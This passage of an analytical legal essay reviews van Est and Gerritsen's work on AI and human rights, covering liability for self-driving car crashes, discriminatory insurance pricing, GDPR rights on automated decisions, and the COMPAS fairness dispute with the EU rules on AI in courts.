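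Evidence about who was controlling the car can also help the manufacturer. After a fatal crash into a house in Texas, US investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Who should pay

Van Est and Gerritsen wrote that designers, programmers, manufacturers, sellers and users could share liability, that developers could bear it alone, or that lawmakers could choose something in between. They called this "a matter of choice" but thought that the manufacturer should be responsible as a principal rule, which was also the German transport minister's view. They gave little argument for the rule, but the case for it is good because the manufacturer designs the car, holds most of the evidence and can spread the cost of accidents across all its buyers. The rule would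 need exceptions for owners who tamper with the software or refuse safety updates.

They also drew on proposals from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, most of which the Parliament adopted in February 2017. The proposals would make liability proportionate to the instructions a person had given the robot and to the robot's autonomy. Producers would have to take out insurance, and a fund would compensate victims whom insurance didn't cover. Insurance and a fund are more practical, since they would pay victims before anyone had measured a car's autonomy. The Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which might then have to compensate for the damage they caused.

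The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe took a very different position in April 2017. Clause 9.1.1 of its recommendation states that a human being is responsible for an act in all circumstances. The creators, owners and managers of an AI system cannot avoid accountability for human rights violations by blaming the system's "independent" decisions. The committee's draft had only listed who might be to blame for a car crash.

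Clause 9.1.1 rules out blaming the car, but it does not settle whom the pedestrian should sue. It names three groups without ranking them, and it applies to human rights violations, which most road accidents are not.

Van Est and Gerritsen asked the Council of Europe for guidelines on dividing liability. The Council's 1959 convention on compulsory motor insurance came into force, but its 1973 convention on liability for damage by motor vehicles never received enough ratifications. Leblanc records in *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention* that PACE adopted a report on autonomous vehicles in October 2020. The detailed rules on compensation, however, have come from the EU and national parliaments.

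### The EU's new product liability rules

The most important of these rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The new directive also expressly counts software as a product. If faulty software makes a car defective, the pedestrian can claim from the car manufacturer, the software company or both, without having to work out each company's share of the liability.

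The directive also makes proof easier. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence;
- the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the car obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

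If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the car was probably defective or that a defect probably caused the injury. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions solve much of the problem of proof that van Est and Gerritsen described at levels 3 and 4.

As long as manufacturers control a car's software, they also remain liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates the car needs to stay safe. If a defect and an inattentive driver together cause a crash, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured pedestrian by blaming the driver. Van Est and Gerritsen could have cited this rule from the 1985 directive. EU law had therefore already settled part of how liability is divided between driver and manufacturer, at least once the victim had proved a defect.

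The directive still does not decide whether a road authority is responsible when a public transmitter fails. Manufacturers can generally still avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that may matter for software that learns. Above all, the new rules cover only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so cars already on the road stay under the 1985 directive.

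National laws must also put the directive into effect. Germany's new law covers software and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Such a delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

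### The failed AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission had proposed a second directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link in some cases, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. It did not include the strict liability for operators of high-risk systems the Parliament had requested in 2020. The Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected no agreement among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October.

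A pedestrian hit by a defective car loses little from this, because product liability and motor insurance cover most of the same claims. The loss is greater for someone who has to prove that a road authority or a fleet operator used an AI system carelessly.

### German and British law

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in June 2017 to allow cars that drive themselves while a driver stays ready to take over. Anyone who activates the system still counts as the driver. The Bundesrat, the chamber representing the federal states, had complained that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto drivers, according to a Bundestag document. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the amendment left the keeper liable and doubled the maximum amounts payable. A 2021 law permitted level 4 vehicles in approved areas. A technical supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle from outside, and the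 keeper must insure against the supervisor's liability, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

German law makes the keeper pay first, so the pedestrian does not have to prove who or what was driving. The keeper's insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Van Est and Gerritsen preferred to make the manufacturer pay first.

Britain chose a similar solution in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim and may then claim from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to prove that a driver was negligent, but the rule covers only vehicles the government has recognised as self-driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable to regulators for how each authorised car drives. It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for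 how the car drives while the system is in control, and bans marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself. The government planned to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In the best-known recent case, the car was only at level 2, so neither British act would have simplified the insurer's position. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025).

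In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The case casts doubt on van Est and Gerritsen's view that liability is fairly clear up to level 2. That view depends on the driver being in complete control at all times, and a driver who relies too much on assistance is not. The choice of liability rule also makes a large difference to victims. In Florida, where the jury divided the blame, Tesla had to pay compensation only for its own share. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer liable for a defect would owe bystanders full compensation even if the driver was mostly to blame, although European courts would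 be very unlikely to add $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the appeal court to overturn the verdict and argues that product liability law should not force carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment thrown out. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, failing that, they ask the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million.

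## Profiling and court software: discrimination and the right to a fair trial

People who are turned down for a job or charged more for insurance because of software often don't know that this has happened. Van Est and Gerritsen discussed such cases under the prohibition of discrimination in Article 14 of the ECHR. They discussed software that helps judges in relation to the right to a fair trial in Article 6.

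### How biased data leads to biased decisions

A machine learning program finds patterns that link information about people to outcomes in past cases, then uses them to predict outcomes in new cases. If a company trains a program on old hiring decisions made by managers who favoured men, the program learns to predict whom those managers would have chosen, so it favours men too. Removing the applicants' sex from the data doesn't solve the problem, because schools, hobbies and career breaks carry much of the same information. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

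Bias can also enter through the choice of what to measure. Police records show arrests, which are not the same as crimes. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, a program trained on their records will overestimate crime there.

Van Est and Gerritsen took their account of biased data from legal and technical research from 2016, and the account has held up well. They also noted that software can reduce bias, for instance by pointing out loaded words in job advertisements. They were less careful when they repeated the view that profiling is "inherently discriminatory" if it decides who gets what. Profiling always sorts people into groups, but the law forbids only some grounds for sorting. For example, a car insurer may charge reckless drivers more, and a website does not breach an EU equality directive merely by charging rich visitors more.

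### The dispute over car insurance

Their main example of discrimination that is hard to prove came from the United States. In April 2017 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and the magazine *Consumer Reports* compared more than 100,000 car insurance premiums in four states with what insurers had paid out on claims in each postal district. All the premiums were quoted for a 30-year-old woman with a safe record. ProPublica reported in *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* that some insurers charged her on average 30% more in mostly minority districts than in whiter districts with similar claims costs. In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged at least 10% more. Insurers paid out about $172 per car each year in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority part of Chicago, and $216 in mostly white Lake View. Yet Geico quoted the woman $409 in East Garfield Park and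 $338 in Lake View.

James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, replied for the industry in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). He objected that ProPublica had compared one driver's premium with the losses of all drivers in a district. Suppose people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost an insurer $200 and those who drive 5,000 miles cost $100. If everyone in a minority district drives 5,000 miles, the average cost there is $100. A fair insurer would still charge $200 to someone who drives 10,000 miles, but by ProPublica's measure that person would seem to pay double the proper price.

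In Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), ProPublica and *Consumer Reports* answered that they had repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles with consistent results. The profiles varied the driver's age and sex and the number of drivers and cars. They mentioned no variation in mileage, so their reply doesn't fully answer Lynch's objection. Their better point is that insurers criticised the use of average losses while keeping their own losses secret. Nationwide had disclosed its losses in California, and when ProPublica used them for one of Nationwide's subsidiaries, the gap grew from 14% to 21%.

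In *Rating Automobile Insurance*, Lynch (2021) later showed state legislators industry figures that he said gave no sign of overcharging. The figures were apparently the share of premiums that insurers paid out in claims, which in Chicago was 55.0% in minority neighbourhoods and 53.8% elsewhere. Comparing all the drivers in an area with all the claims there avoids the flaw in ProPublica's method. But the figures came from the insurers' trade association, and an industry average cannot show whether a particular company overcharged.

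Van Est and Gerritsen concluded that individuals can hardly prove discrimination without the insurers' data or formulas, and did not treat it as proven themselves. The dispute supports their conclusion, because two news organisations with far more resources than any policyholder worked on the study for over a year and still could not settle the matter.

### Where data protection law helps

The 1995 data protection directive restricted decisions made by software alone if they had legal effects or otherwise significantly affected a person. The person could demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Van Est and Gerritsen thought this only partly helped, because people seldom notice such decisions. Someone who was never shown a job advertisement, for example, would not know to contest that decision. Some practices, such as filtering someone's news, might not affect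 a person significantly enough for the rule to apply.

Data protection law also generally doesn't cover data that nobody can link to a person, even indirectly. In 2012 the travel site Orbitz reportedly steered Apple users towards more expensive hotels, which a site can do without knowing who they are. This gap in the law is probably narrower than van Est and Gerritsen suggested, because IP addresses and cookies often count as personal data.

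Article 22 of the GDPR keeps much the same rule as the old directive, and other articles require companies to tell people about automated decisions without waiting for a request. Since May 2022, EU consumer law has also required online shops to say when software has personalised a price. Shops don't have to say by how much, so customers may know that their price was personalised but not whether they paid more than others.

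### Equality law and the burden of proof

The biggest weakness in the discussion of discrimination is that it leaves out the EU's equality directives. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The prohibition applies even if nobody intended the disadvantage. The directive binds private companies that offer goods and services to the public, so a European insurer could not defend itself merely by saying, as the American industry did, that it collects no data on race.

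The directive also makes discrimination easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that it did not discriminate. The EU's Court of Justice had developed this idea in *Danfoss* (1989), where employees could not work out how their employer calculated their pay. The Court held that if women showed they earned less on average than men, the employer had to justify its system. In *D.H. v. the Czech Republic* (2007), a case about Roma children in special schools, the European Court of Human Rights accepted statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination under Article 14, the article from which van Est and Gerritsen had started.

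Equality law can apply even where nobody processes personal data. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that a practice covering a whole district could be discriminatory, and that a shopkeeper there could complain although she was not Roma. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court.

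In Europe, figures like ProPublica's might therefore be enough to make an insurer justify its prices. An insurer whose premiums closely matched expected claims would have a good defence, but it would have to produce the data to prove it. Someone must still collect the figures first, which is expensive. The directives cover race and sex in the sale of services, but they cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation mainly at work. Article 14 does not fill this gap, because it binds states and applies only in connection with another Convention right.

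Human rights law has been more effective when the state does the profiling. The Dutch government agreed with the Rathenau Instituut about the risks of discrimination. Yet it had a system, SyRI, that linked records on matters such as benefits, taxes and housing to flag people for possible fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the ECHR, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods.

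### When a credit score counts as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in a German case about credit scores, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the decisions.

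In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have obtained the reasons from anyone, because SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation and the bank would not have had the information.

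The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person objects. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation with suitable safeguards allows them, or if the person explicitly consents. The prohibition partly addresses the worry about decisions that people never notice, because a regulator can act without a complaint from the person affected. But the regulator still has to find out about the decision, and in this case it had rejected the woman's complaint. A bank can also avoid the rule by giving real weight to other information, or perhaps by having an employee review each file, if that employee can and sometimes does depart from the score.

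### The right to an explanation

Van Est and Gerritsen contradicted themselves on whether people have a right to an explanation. They wrote that the GDPR provides no "feasible" right to one, but their recommendation on the same page asked for accountability in addition to "the current 'right to explanation'". They may have meant the existing right to ask about the logic behind a decision, which they had just mentioned, but if so, they failed to explain why that right was not enough.

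Gerritsen and van Est cited *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) for the view that the GDPR gives no such right. In that paper, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed". Its preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but its binding articles require only "meaningful information about the logic involved". Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the right was not illusory, even though no single provision uses that name.

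The EU's Court of Justice settled the matter in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good. The Court held that the GDPR gives people in this position a right to an explanation. The agency must describe what it actually did, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

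Giving someone a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. An agency might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), so one of them, whom van Est and Gerritsen cited against the right to an explanation, also helped to show how it could work. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

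Van Est and Gerritsen were therefore wrong about the GDPR, though their reading was defensible in 2017. Even so, an explanation does little against discrimination. A woman may learn from it that her address lowered her score, but not that the same rule lowers the scores of most people from her ethnic group. She would need figures about other people to find that out, and the right to an explanation does not cover those.

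### Software in simple court cases

Van Est and Gerritsen were more optimistic about courts. They accepted that software could speed up simple cases and make rulings more consistent, provided the judge remained responsible for the decision. They drew on a 2007 proposal by the legal scholar Van den Hoogen to require judges to record any departure from the software's advice.

That last rule could do harm on its own. If judges have to record every disagreement with the software but don't have to explain why they agree with it, they have a reason to agree. Judges who follow its advice should have to give their own reasons too.

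Van Est and Gerritsen worried mainly that biased software could make a court partial. But impartiality under Article 6(1) usually concerns the judge's own prejudice or links to a party, and a judge with neither may still rely on a program that makes more mistakes about one group. Article 14 fits that problem better. Decisions about pretrial detention fall mainly under Article 5, the right to liberty, which van Est and Gerritsen did not discuss in this context.

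### The COMPAS dispute

Their example of biased court software, COMPAS, was again American. The program, made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes how American courts use such scores at every stage from setting bail onwards. ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they faced new charges within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

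According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS wrongly flagged 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, rating 48% of those who reoffended as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants who reoffended.

Northpointe replied that a score meant much the same whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, likewise rejected the charge of bias. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall reoffending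 rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. But Barenstein also reported that the error had little effect on the share of people wrongly flagged, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

Both sides were right about their numbers. An invented example with two groups of 100 people shows how this is possible.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the software flags | 60 | 20 |
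| Correct flags | 36 | 12 |
| Wrong flags | 24 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a wrong flag | 24 of 50 (48%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A judge who sees a flag can trust it equally in both groups. But a person in group A who will not reoffend is almost five times as likely to get a wrong flag as such a person in group B. The difference follows from simple arithmetic. If *p* is the share of people who reoffend, *v* the share of flags that are correct and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the software flags, then:

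share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

For group A this gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.72, or 48%, and for group B 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.60, or 10%. To bring group A down to 10% while keeping 60% of flags correct, the software could wrongly flag only five people in that group. It could then correctly flag only seven or eight, and would miss more than 40 of the group's 50 reoffenders.

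Alexandra Chouldechova analysed this conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). The conflict disappears only if the software predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and both conditions are extremely rare, as *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) explains. In ProPublica's sample, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

A rule that court software must be "unbiased" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which errors count. For pre-trial detention, there is a good case for treating wrong flags as the most important error, since they can lead to people being jailed before any court has convicted them. The reoffending rates are also questionable because they are based on arrests and charges. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the "correct" flags reflect policing rather than behaviour.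 Van Est and Gerritsen sensibly added that the software's real impact "might not be that clear", but they did not explain the conflict between the two measures.

### Evidence that nobody can check

They also saw a danger to equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case and contest the other's evidence. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt had argued that this principle would need rethinking once neither lawyers nor judges could check how police software reached its conclusions. She wanted such software to log what it did and why.

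ProPublica reported that Northpointe based COMPAS scores on 137 questions but did not publish the calculations, so defendants could not see what had raised their scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court still let judges consider COMPAS when sentencing. It required written warnings about the program's limits and did not allow the score to determine the sentence.

The European Court of Human Rights has since taken a stricter view of digital evidence, though not yet of risk scores. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because he had allegedly used the messaging app ByLock. The Court found a violation of Article 6(1), partly because the defence had not received the raw data or had a real chance to challenge it. The same reasoning should apply to a risk score that weighs heavily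 in a conviction or sentence. This makes equality of arms a stronger basis than impartiality for objecting to secret software, because the defendant does not first have to prove the software is biased.

### Minimum norms for courts

Van Est and Gerritsen asked the Council of Europe for minimum norms on AI in courts, so that protection would not vary from country to country. PACE repeated the request in Recommendation 2102, but the ministers did not address it in their reply. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) nevertheless adopted such norms in December 2018, in an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems.

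CEPEJ's charter closely matches what Gerritsen and van Est had wanted. Under the charter, courts should tell people if AI has processed their case, and people should be able to object and have a court hear them directly. Judges should be able to review the data behind a result and must remain free to depart from it. Outside experts should be able to audit the software. CEPEJ also discussed COMPAS and advised "the most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal cases. In 2023 it added a tool for checking software against the charter, and the Council of Europe's advisory body of judges said that technology may assist judges but must not replace them, though neither these documents nor the charter are binding on courts.

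The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Developers of such systems will have to examine their training data for bias, build in logging and make human oversight possible. These rules don't cover software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them is based on a high-risk system, even if a human made the final decision. The high-risk category includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not of car insurance.

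These duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and credit scoring, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A ban on predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits has applied since February 2025. A program like COMPAS may fall outside the ban because it also uses criminal records.

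Council of Europe members outside the EU, such as Türkiye and the United Kingdom, have only the charter and the general guarantees of the ECHR. Even within the EU, the AI Act requires developers to look for bias but does not specify which of the two measures in the COMPAS dispute they should use. The Act also requires logging, but that duty alone does not entitle a defendant to see the logs. A defence lawyer must rely on national procedure and Article 6 of the ECHR to get them.
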